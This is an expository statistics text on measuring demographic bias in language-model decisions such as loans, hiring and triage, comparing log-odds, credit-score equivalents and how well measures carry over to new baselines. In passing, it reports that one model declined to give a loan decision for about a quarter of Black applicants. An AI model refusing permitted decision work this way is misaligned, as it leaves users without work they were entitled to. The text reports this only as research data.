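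Social scientists have a similar problem when they compare coefficients from logistic regressions. We can think of a yes/no decision as coming from a hidden score:

score = b × x + s × e

Here x is something the researcher measured, b is its effect, e is random variation of a standard size, and s scales that variation. The answer is yes if the score is above a cut-off, which we can set to 0. Doubling both b and s doubles every score but leaves every answer the same, so the researcher cannot work out b from the answers alone. The regression estimates b/s, the effect relative to the *residual variation*, which comes from everything the researcher did not measure.

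Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, illustrated this with promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Williams (2024), in a work of the same title, reproduces the results. The coefficient for time spent as an assistant professor was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, a ratio of 0.74, and the intercepts had nearly the same ratio, 0.76. We would expect a common ratio if women's promotions depended more on things the regression left out, so the smaller coefficient for women may not mean that time in the job helped them less.

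Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, extends the warning about comparing groups to comparisons across samples, time points and regressions with different variables. She points out that omitting a variable changes the log-odds coefficients of the remaining variables, even if it is unrelated to them. Averaging over strong and weak applications causes the same shrinkage.

The effect appears in the mortgage experiment. Bowen and colleagues paired every loan application with both a Black and a white applicant, so race is unrelated to the applicant's debts. Yet in their logistic regressions, the coefficient for Black applicants was −1.19 without the debt-to-income ratio and −1.33 with it. The coefficient for credit score also grew, from 0.59 to 0.67 per standard deviation. The ratio of the two coefficients' sizes hardly changed, at 2.00 and 1.99 (our calculation).

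For a language model, the residual variation includes sampling randomness and every detail of the application that the regression omits. At temperature 0, only the omitted details remain. If two models give race the same weight, but one also gives a large weight to property values and the regression omits them, that model's race coefficient will be smaller.

Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replies to Mood that researchers often can make these comparisons. They disagree partly about the coefficient's purpose. For each model, the log-odds gap correctly measures how much a change of race alters the odds of approval in a particular test. Mood's warning applies when researchers take a larger gap as proof of a stronger underlying preference.

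### Comparing a demographic change with a paraphrase

One way to put a log-odds gap in context is to check how much the same model's log-odds shift when nothing important changes. Yang and colleagues did this with the 70 DiscrimEval questions on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

They compared the white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles: two genders, four races and eight ages. For each of the 980 combinations of question and profile, they had a language model paraphrase the reference version, changing about as many tokens as the demographic edit had changed. This matching is necessary because longer edits have larger effects. In the medical experiment, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of one model's answers about whether a patient could manage at home, while those that altered 60% changed 14%.

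The table gives six of the 14 comparisons. The shifts are average changes in the log-odds of yes, and the p-value is the smallest from five measures of change.

| Profile | Shift, 8B | Smallest p-value, 8B | Shift, 70B | Smallest p-value, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | +0.21 | 0.010 | +0.33 | 0.048 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | 0.041 | +0.70 | 0.161 |
| Black | +0.25 | 0.033 | +1.00 | 0.032 |
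| Native American | +0.19 | 0.077 | +0.89 | 0.089 |
| Age 20 | −0.09 | 0.089 | +0.06 | 0.007 |
| Age 100 | −0.16 | 0.144 | −0.72 | 0.044 |

In log-odds, the larger model favors the Black profile four times as strongly as the smaller model does. But neither model responded significantly more to any of the 14 profiles than to a paraphrase of similar length. For the Black profile, the smallest p-values are almost the same in the two models. That could be because the larger model's log-odds also move further when the wording changes. We could check this by comparing how far the paraphrases shift each model's log-odds.

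The five measures are:

- The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the likelier answer changes.
- *Mutual information* measures how well the answers to one version predict the answers to the other.
- The *phi coefficient* is the correlation between the two sets of yes/no answers.
- The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the probabilities have moved.
- The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is a symmetric version of it that runs from 0 to 1.

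For the two divergences, Yang and colleagues subtracted the paraphrase's value from the demographic edit's value on each question, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. For the other three, they redrew the 70 questions at random 1,000 times to see how much the result varied.

Running many tests makes it likely that some will look significant by luck. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%. Yang and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 14 gave them a threshold of about 0.0036. They counted a profile as significant if any of its five measures passed, so the correction doesn't account for testing five measures per profile.

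### Why the paraphrase test can miss bias

None of the five measures shows which group a change favors. Suppose changing the applicant's race raises the log-odds by 1 on every question, while paraphrases raise them by 1 on half of the questions and lower them by 1 on the other half. The average shift is +1 for race, which is clear favoritism, and 0 for paraphrases. But the five measures would hardly distinguish the two edits, because both move the log-odds equally far on every question.

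For the professor and nurse biographies, Yang and colleagues used a regression that accounts for direction, and it easily detected the gender shift. They say this regression applies less directly to DiscrimEval, where every profile is compared with a single reference. Researchers could still run a simpler signed test there by subtracting the paraphrase's shift in log-odds from the demographic shift on each question, then checking whether the average differs from zero.

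The number of questions also limits which effects the t-test can detect. We calculate that with 70 questions and a significance threshold of 0.0036, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the demographic edit's average effect exceeds the paraphrase's by at least 0.43 standard deviations of the difference between them.

Saturation makes effects even harder to detect. A log-odds shift of 1.0 gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.041 at a baseline of 50% but only 0.001 at 99% (our calculation). Yang and colleagues describe the two divergences as their most sensitive measures, and their simulations support this. The other three measures rarely detected moderate effects, and mutual information and the phi coefficient detected nothing when a model had answered yes to 99 of 100 cases. Effects also had to be larger to be detected in the 70B model because its answers were more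 confident.

The test can detect a very strong effect. When the researchers swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's changed. But the comparison can be too strict when a paraphrase accidentally alters the meaning of a case, because the demographic edit then has to exceed a real effect instead of noise.

The p-values are at most weak evidence of a demographic effect. In 10 of the 28 comparisons across both models, at least one of the five measures had a p-value below 0.05 before correction. If demographics had no more effect than a paraphrase, and the measures were independent, we would expect about six. The expected number is probably lower because the measures overlap, but the comparisons also share a reference profile, which makes low p-values more likely to occur together.

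Yang and colleagues cautiously interpret their result as a failure to distinguish the demographic effect from the effect of paraphrasing. The result is a good reason not to call the larger model four times as biased, but it doesn't show that either model is unbiased.

### The qualification equivalent

If the application contains a number that ought to matter, such as a credit score, we can use it as the unit of measurement. The *qualification equivalent* is the change in that number that would move the decision as much as the demographic change does:

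qualification equivalent = demographic shift in log-odds / change in log-odds per unit of the qualification

The table compares three imaginary models (our calculation).

| Model | Log-odds per credit-score point | Shift for Black applicants | Gap at a 50% baseline | Qualification equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | −0.4 | −10 points | 20 credit-score points |
| B | 0.05 | −1.0 | −23 points | 20 credit-score points |
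| C | 0.05 | −0.4 | −10 points | 8 credit-score points |

Models A and B have very different gaps in both log-odds and percentage points, but each treats a Black applicant like a white applicant whose credit score is 20 points lower. Running model A at a temperature of 0.4 would give it the same approval probabilities as model B. Models A and C have equal log-odds gaps, but measured in credit-score points, the penalty in model A is two and a half times the penalty in model C.

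The ratio stays the same because a change in temperature divides both parts by the same factor. Omitted variables also tend to shrink both parts together, as they did in the mortgage regressions.

On a graph of approval against credit score, the percentage-point gap is the vertical distance between the two groups' curves, and the qualification equivalent is the horizontal distance. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change horizontal distances, so the qualification equivalent is the same whether that axis shows probability, log-odds or probit units.

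Models A and B are equally biased in the sense that, in each, being Black has the same effect as having a credit score 20 points lower. At the 50% mark, that effect is a loss of 10 percentage points in A and 23 in B, because B responds more strongly to every small difference between borderline applicants. Away from the middle, B's curve flattens sooner, so race matters less there than it does in A.

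Over a wide range of applicants, these differences cancel out. If applicants were spread evenly over credit scores from 300 to 850, and the approval rate were 50% at the middle of that range, the average gap would be 3.6 percentage points for both A and B, and 1.5 for C (our calculation). Real applicants are not spread evenly, so a lender with mostly borderline applicants would still find a larger gap with model B.

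### Mortgage gaps in credit-score points

Bowen and colleagues express their results this way and call the measure the "credit score equivalent". GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants. A 61-point increase in credit score, one standard deviation in the experiment, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The penalty for being Black is therefore 8.5/4.3 × 61, or about 120 credit-score points.

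This calculation uses percentage points, but saturation affects both numbers. For small effects, each number is roughly a shift in log-odds multiplied by the slope p(1 − p), and the slope cancels in the ratio. The logistic regression coefficients give almost the same result, 122 points (our calculation).

We calculated the equivalents for the individual models from the published regressions. The eighth model, a small Llama 3, approved every application.

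| Model | Overall approval rate | Black–white gap | Effect of 61 more credit-score points | Penalty in credit-score points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 58% | −31.9 points | +29.2 points | 67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | −9.8 points | +12.7 points | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | −8.3 points | +13.8 points | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | +0.3 points | +7.5 points | −2 |
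| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 91% | −8.5 points | +4.3 points | 120 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | −1.1 points | +0.9 points | 75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | −0.3 points | +0.6 points | 31 |

The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has by far the largest gap in percentage points, but GPT-4 Turbo has the largest penalty in credit-score points. The 95% intervals for the penalty are about 63 to 70 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99 to 142 for GPT-4 Turbo, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal (our calculation, treating the two coefficients as independent). Claude 3 Sonnet also ranks higher by penalty, with a gap of about 1 percentage point but a penalty of 75 credit-score points, although the interval for that penalty runs from roughly 45 to 105. The gap for Llama 3 70B is not statistically significant, and its penalty could easily be zero. The figure for Claude 3 Opus covers only the applications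 it answered, and it declined to give a decision for about a quarter of the Black applicants.

The 120-point figure for GPT-4 Turbo is large partly because the model gave little weight to credit scores. A model that ignored credit scores would have an infinite credit-score equivalent even if its racial gap were tiny. Readers therefore need to see the racial gap and the effect of credit scores separately, as well as their ratio.

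The credit-score equivalent of the penalty also depends on whose response to credit score goes into the denominator. Bowen and colleagues describe the penalty as equal to a 120-point drop in a white applicant's score, but the 4.3 percentage points they divide by is an average over Black and white applicants. White applicants were already close to 100% approval, and 61 more credit-score points raised their approval rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Using 1.9 instead of 4.3 gives a penalty of about 270 points, far more than the 150-point range of scores in the experiment. The same substitution in the logistic regression raises the penalty only from 122 to 144 points (our calculation), so log-odds are the safer choice for calculating the ratio when approval rates are high.

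A repeat of the GPT-4 Turbo test suggests that the credit-score equivalent can be more stable than the percentage-point gap. When Bowen and colleagues reran the test three months later, the approval gap rose from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points. The effect of credit score also rose, from 4.3 to 6.5 percentage points, so the equivalent only rose from about 120 to 127 credit-score points. For interest rates, however, the equivalent rose from 31 to 40 (our calculation).

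The credit-score equivalent also varies between decisions by the same model. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo penalized Black applicants by 120 credit-score points when deciding on approval but only about 30 when suggesting an interest rate. Across the models, the averages were 52 points for approvals and 24 for interest rates. Bowen and colleagues compare their approval average with a 37-point penalty for minority borrowers in a study of American car loans. That study measured interest rates, so their interest-rate average of 24 is the closer comparison.

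When names replaced the explicit racial label, GPT-4 Turbo's penalty in approvals fell sharply, to about 15 credit-score points (our calculation). A lender may find 15 points easier to judge than a gap of 1.3 percentage points at an approval rate of 91%.

### Approval and confidence across credit scores

The more recent mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann used 20 credit score bands instead of three values, along with different incomes, loan amounts, locations and loan-to-value ratios. For each application, they recorded Gemma 3's decision and its log-odds of approval, which they call the *decision margin*.

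The reported approval rates of 27.27% and 27.13% correspond to 409 approvals for white-associated names and 407 for Black-associated names, out of 1,500 each. This difference of two approvals matches the 22 pairs with different decisions, of which 12 favored the white-associated name and 10 favored the Black-associated name. An exact test on those pairs gives the published p-value of 0.83. We calculate that the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 points in favor of Black-associated names to 0.7 points in favor of white-associated names.

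An overall rate of 27% could hide opposite gaps at low and high credit scores, so Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the two groups within each credit-score band. The differences in approval rates and decision margins were small and not statistically significant. The margins make this result more convincing because they could have revealed a shift too small to change any decisions. The researchers found similar parity in a Llama and a Qwen model.

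Gemma's margin also suggests that a qualification equivalent would make sense only at credit scores above about 600. The margin was negative at low scores and rose steadily only from about 600, where approvals also began to rise. Below that, a higher score may not raise the log-odds at all, so dividing by its effect could give a huge or meaningless number. A single line fitted to all 20 bands would mix the two regions.

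### When the conversion works

The simple ratio requires log-odds to rise in a roughly straight line with the qualification. The experiment by Bowen and colleagues used three credit scores, which are barely enough to check this. If the relationship is curved, researchers can instead measure the horizontal distance between the curves for the two groups. For a Black applicant with a score of 700, they would find the credit score at which a white applicant has the same log-odds, then repeat this at other scores.

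The ratio is also valid only if the qualification has the same slope for both groups, since otherwise the horizontal distance changes along the curve. In percentage points, GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap was clearly larger at low credit scores, high debts and high loan-to-value ratios, but when Bowen and colleagues tested these patterns one at a time in logistic regressions, none was statistically significant. A roughly constant equivalent is therefore plausible for this model, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences in slope.

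To compare models, researchers need a qualification that is relevant to the decision and appears in the same form in every prompt. Credit score works for mortgages, and years of experience might work for some jobs. The DiscrimEval questions share no such number, so it is more practical to compare the demographic effect with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. Researchers could divide the average demographic shift by the standard deviation of the shifts caused by paraphrasing, both in log-odds. That ratio would also stay the same at any temperature, but it would compare the demographic effect with noise rather than with a factor that should influence the decision.

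## Comparing kinds of decision and predicting the gap at a new approval rate

A credit score can serve as a common unit for comparing two models' decisions on the same mortgage applications, but not for comparing mortgage decisions with hiring or medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Researchers who want to compare kinds of decision, or predict a model's gap for a new set of applicants, have to assume that some measure of the gap stays the same when the baseline approval rate changes. Medical statisticians disagree about which measure, if any, does.

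### Why loans, jobs and triage are hard to compare

When two models judge the same loan applications, only the model differs. Between loans and triage, almost everything else differs too.

Kinds of decision differ most obviously in their baseline approval rates. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, approved 56% of loans and escalated 36% of emergency patients. This difference would barely change the gap if every case had the average chance of a yes. A log-odds shift of 0.3 would then produce a gap of about 7.2 percentage points at either rate (our calculation).

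The spread of cases could matter more, because the audit used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. If the models nearly always escalated about four of the 12 patients and almost never escalated the others, changing a patient's name could hardly affect any decision.

The available qualifications also differ between decisions. In the study by Chupilkin, the loan applicant and the prospective tenant both have a credit score of 680, with incomes of $50,000 and $60,000 respectively. The job applicant has eight years of experience and has managed a team of 15, but has no credit score. A qualification equivalent measured in credit-score points could therefore be used to compare the loan with the apartment, but not with the job. Even when comparing the loan with the apartment, a landlord may have good reason to give a credit score less weight than a bank does.

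Finally, a wrongful denial does more harm in some settings than in others. A rejected borrower can apply to another bank, while a patient could die if the model wrongly fails to escalate their case. None of the three measures of the gap accounts for this difference in harm, so equal gaps in lending and triage would not mean equal harm.

### Which measure carries over

Statisticians call a measure *portable* if its value in one population also holds in another with a different baseline. Suppose a model approves 50% of applicants with the reference profile and 57.4% of applicants from another group, which is a log-odds gap of 0.3. The table shows the approval rates we calculated for the second group at two new baselines, depending on which measure stays constant.

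| Measure that stays constant | Rate at a 10% baseline | Rate at a 90% baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage-point gap, 7.4 | 17.4% | 97.4% |
| Approval ratio, 0.87 | 11.5% | 103.4% (impossible) |
| Denial ratio, 1.17 | 23.4% | 91.5% |
| Log-odds gap, 0.3 | 13.0% | 92.4% |

A test at a single baseline cannot show which row is right. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists conversion formulas for differences, ratios, odds ratios and other measures, but each formula relies on the assumption that its measure stays constant as the baseline changes.

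Colnet and colleagues show that each measure is the natural one under some model of how the effect works. The odds ratio is natural under a logistic model, such as the constant-shift model. They also prove that, among collapsible measures, only the percentage-point gap can separate an effect from the baseline both for individual cases and for a whole population. For yes/no outcomes, the proof covers only baselines that leave enough room for the effect.

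Colnet and colleagues illustrate an effect that doesn't fit this pattern with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived. It adds 16.7 percentage points to the death rate among people with no other risk of death, and 6.7 points among people with a 60% risk of dying anyway. But the survival rate falls by one-sixth in both groups. They conclude that a ratio should count the people whose outcome the treatment could have changed, an idea they trace to a 1958 article by Sheps.

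The approval ratio is the natural measure if changing the applicant's race only turns approvals into denials, and the denial ratio is the natural measure if it only turns denials into approvals. This is easy to check with matched applications. In the Gemma 3 mortgage test, decisions changed in both directions about equally often, so neither ratio fits those results.

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for the odds ratio in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, arguing that medicine should use it instead of the risk ratio, the medical equivalent of the approval ratio. They show algebraically that if the odds ratio is fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as an outcome becomes more common. They also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common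 the outcome was.

The choice between the odds ratio and the risk ratio can change a treatment decision. In one published example, a prostate cancer therapy has an odds ratio of 0.64 for death from the disease and a risk ratio of 0.75. If the risk of death without treatment is 10%, doctors must treat 30 patients to prevent one death according to the odds ratio, or 40 according to the risk ratio. We calculated these numbers ourselves because the published figures, 58 and 80, correspond to a risk of 5%, not the stated 10%.

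Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, replied that pooling trials of unrelated treatments could hide a relationship that exists for each treatment. They calculated the correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk within each of 40,243 meta-analyses of at least three studies. The correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in nearly half of the meta-analyses, and most correlations were negative.

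This is weaker evidence against portability than it looks. With only three studies, a third of such rank correlations would exceed 0.5 by chance (our calculation). Random error also tends to make the correlation negative, because an untreated group that happens to have many bad outcomes raises the measured baseline and lowers the odds ratio.

The second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021), makes a stronger argument. It calls the algebra circular because the algebra assumes a constant odds ratio and then finds that the odds ratio is portable. Xiao, Chu and colleagues also compared both ratios in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that portability varied by setting and that neither ratio was portable everywhere. Doi's group still defends its claim in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022).

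Many researchers expect the percentage-point gap to vary more between studies than either ratio does, but Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* that others have challenged the arguments for this view.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Campbell and Jansen, 2026) points out that a constant odds ratio is possible at every baseline approval rate, whereas a constant risk ratio can require probabilities above 100%. This makes a constant odds ratio a reasonable starting assumption, but whether it holds for a given language model has to be tested.

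Even if the odds ratio between two groups is the same for every individual case, the odds ratio between their average approval rates doesn't carry over to a new approval rate, because it also depends on the mix of cases (a property called non-collapsibility). In simulations, *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) finds that the case-level log-odds gap carries over to a new population without bias if the same characteristics modify the effects of the treatments in the same way, but the gap between averages doesn't carry over even then. A prediction of the gap at a new approval rate should therefore start from individual cases.

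### Predicting the gap for new applicants

If researchers have the new applications and can run the model on them, they should change the demographic detail and measure the gap directly. A prediction is useful when they know only roughly who will apply, for example because a lender plans to accept weaker applicants. It takes four steps:

1. Run each test application with the reference profile and again with the other profile, then subtract the first log-odds from the second. This gives the shift dᵢ for each application.
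2. Check whether the shift varies with the strength of the case. If it does, estimate it separately for weak, borderline and strong applications.
3. Estimate the baseline probability pᵢ for each application in the expected pool, or at least for each type of application.
4. Add the appropriate shift to each application's log-odds, convert the result back into a probability and subtract pᵢ.

In symbols, the predicted gap is

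average of [1 / (1 + e^(−(logit pᵢ + dᵢ))) − pᵢ]

Multiplying this average by the number of applicants gives the expected change in approvals.

Colnet and colleagues call this strategy generalizing the conditional outcomes. It works for any measure, because researchers can calculate a difference, ratio or odds ratio from the predicted rates. But the test has to include the kinds of application in the new pool, and the prediction has to account for every characteristic that affects approval and differs between the pools.

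Researchers should also state what they assume is constant. For example, *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) states the assumption that a risk ratio in breast cancer treatment does not vary with any characteristic, measured or unmeasured, that differs between the trial patients and patients treated in practice.

As an example, take 10,000 applicants from a group that the model favors by d = 0.3, and suppose that the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1. If every applicant has the same baseline probability p, a formula equivalent to one from Doi and colleagues gives the gap directly:

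gap = p(1 − p)(e^d − 1) / (1 + p(e^d − 1))

The same shift in log-odds raises the approval rate from a baseline of 10% to 13.0% in the first pool, and from 50% to 57.4% in the second. This adds 304 approvals in the first pool and 744 in the second, almost two and a half times as many.

These numbers are uncertain because the shift is uncertain. If the 95% interval for the shift runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the interval for additional approvals runs from 94 to 548 at the lower baseline and from 250 to 1,225 at the higher one (our calculation).

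The 304 additional approvals are a net change. Sampling the two answers to each application independently would produce different decisions in about 2,000 pairs at the 10% baseline. Only the version with the favored profile would be approved in 1,174 of them, and only the reference version in 870. Most of these differences come from random sampling. A system that always takes the likelier answer would reject all 10,000 applicants with either profile, because both 10% and 13% are below 50%. Predicting the gap therefore requires specifying how the system turns probabilities into decisions.

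### How a mixed pool changes the prediction

Real applicants have different chances of approval. The table keeps the shift at 0.3 for all 10,000 applicants and varies only the mix of those chances (our calculation).

| Baselines in the pool | Average baseline | Predicted gap | Additional approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 10% | 10% | 3.0 points | 304 |
| 8,000 at 2.5% and 2,000 at 40% | 10% | 2.1 points | 215 |
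| 9,000 at 1% and 1,000 at 91% | 10% | 0.5 points | 53 |
| All at 50% | 50% | 7.4 points | 744 |
| 5,000 at 10% and 5,000 at 90% | 50% | 2.7 points | 272 |

The evenly split pool in the last row has an average baseline of 50% but gains fewer approvals than the pool in which everyone has a 10% chance of approval. With a constant shift and sampled answers, a mixed pool never has a larger gap than a uniform pool with the same average, so a prediction from the average baseline alone is an upper limit on the mixed pool's gap.

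*Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) warns medical researchers that the baseline and the effect in a prediction must be compatible. In the evenly split pool, applying the case-level shift of 0.3 to the average baseline would wrongly predict 744 additional approvals instead of 272. The reverse mistake, applying the log-odds gap of only 0.11 between that pool's average rates to the uniform 50% pool, would predict 272 instead of 744. Xiao and colleagues raise the same objection to Doi's conversion formulas, which don't give the right average when cases differ.

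Dividing applicants into credit-score bands helps but may not be enough, because applicants in the same band still differ in income and debts. Even researchers who estimate the shift from the model's probability of approving each test application have to guess how much future applicants will vary within each band.

The distortion from mixing baselines can also be small. When Campbell and Jansen mix baselines of 12% and 50% in equal parts, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds shrinks only to 0.425. They suspect that this distortion is usually small compared with sampling error, but suggest looking more closely when studies' baselines span more than one or two units of log-odds. Language models' baselines can easily span more than that, as the Qwen3 models' did for the biographies of professors and nurses.

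An average shift can also mislead if the shift depends on the strength of the case. Suppose the average shift in the evenly split pool is 0.3. If the shift is 0.6 for the weak half of applicants and 0 for the strong half, the model approves 342 more applicants. If the shift is 0.6 for the strong half and 0 for the weak half, it approves only 213 more (our calculation).

### Three studies of several kinds of decision

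Three studies from 2026 tested the same models on more than one kind of decision, but each reports its results on a different scale.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured effects in percentage points, testing seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model proposed details that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style, and generated two versions of each application that differed in that detail. The researchers kept statistically significant effects only if the tested model cited the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. The 52 effects that remained ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Between 5% and 20% of pairs got different decisions, many more than these net gaps suggest.

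Claude Sonnet 4 favored minority applicants by 6.0 points when a loan application stated their ethnicity, and favored job applicants with Black-sounding names by 3.7 points. The larger gap doesn't show that the model responded more strongly to race in lending, because a log-odds shift of 0.24 would produce both gaps if the baseline approval rates were 50% for loans and about 79% for jobs (our calculation, assuming similar cases within each task). The cues also differed, and models often respond more strongly to a stated ethnicity than to a name.

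The selection of results makes tasks even harder to compare. If a task has no reported gap for some model, the gap may have been too small to detect, or the model may have openly cited the demographic detail, which led the researchers to exclude the result. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests remove borderline results. But keeping only significant results tends to make the average gap too large, because a gap is more likely to pass the test when chance has exaggerated it.

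Chupilkin used ratings from 0 to 100, and Black applicants received higher average ratings than white applicants for loans, jobs and rental housing. We calculated the last two columns of the table from the published averages.

| Setting | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 100 | Black–white gap | Gap as a share of the distance to 100 | Gap divided by the effect of a degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
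| Credit | 77.3 | 0% | 0.94 points | 4% | 0.6 |
| Hiring | 94.7 | 14.3% | 1.14 points | 21% | 0.5 |
| Rental housing | 88.5 | 1.4% | 1.62 points | 14% | 1.3 |

Housing has the largest gap in points, but hiring has the largest gap relative to the room left on the scale. Dividing each gap by the effect of a university degree puts housing first again and hiring last. Housing ranks first partly because a degree raised its ratings the least, by 1.22 points, and landlords have little reason to care about a degree. That estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 2.29, so housing's ratio of 1.3 could be far off.

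Even the ranking of the three racial gaps in percentage points is uncertain, because their 95% intervals overlap. Chupilkin also held the finances or work history constant within each setting, so differences between settings could come from the particular application rather than the kind of decision. For example, a different rental application might have had a smaller gap.

Converting these ratings to log-odds would not help, because a rating of 77 is not a 77% chance of approval. The effect on decisions would again depend on the cut-off, since a gap of 0.94 points can change the outcome only for applicants rated close to it.

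The direction of a gap is easier to compare, since it doesn't require a common unit. In Chupilkin's study, 14 of the 18 models favored Black applicants for credit, and all 18 did so in hiring and housing. Across all three tasks, every racial effect that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favored the minority group, and every gender effect favored women.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models for ratings from 1 to 5, yes/no decisions and rankings of four candidates. To put the results on a common scale, they divided each demographic gap by the standard deviation of the outcome. In hiring, the models rated candidates with Black-associated names 0.047 points (0.04 standard deviations) higher than candidates with white-associated names. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

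The two figures imply that one standard deviation was roughly 1.2 rating points. The standard deviation depends on how much the applications differed and how much of the scale the models used. If the applications had been more similar and the standard deviation had been 0.4 points, the same gap of 0.047 points would have been 0.12 standard deviations. A standardized gap can therefore be larger in triage than in hiring just because the triage cases were more alike.

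The standard deviation also has a different meaning in the rankings. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. These two effects are comparable in that they use the same unit, although the study could not rule out that they were equally large. The 0.094 in the rankings is not comparable with the 0.04 in the ratings, because ranks from one to four without ties always have a standard deviation of about 1.1, however strong or weak the candidates are, while the standard deviation of ratings depends on the candidates.

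Standardizing doesn't make the tests equally sensitive either. An earlier study of charitable aid found a ranking penalty of 0.067 places for one minority group. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. The lack of a significant gap is therefore much stronger evidence of equal treatment in the hiring rankings than in the triage rankings.

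For yes/no decisions, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the baseline approval rate. It is 50 percentage points at a baseline of 50% and 30 at a baseline of 10%. A log-odds shift of 0.3 produces gaps of 7.4 and 3.0 points at these baselines, or 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations (our calculation). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the difference between the two gaps but does not remove it.
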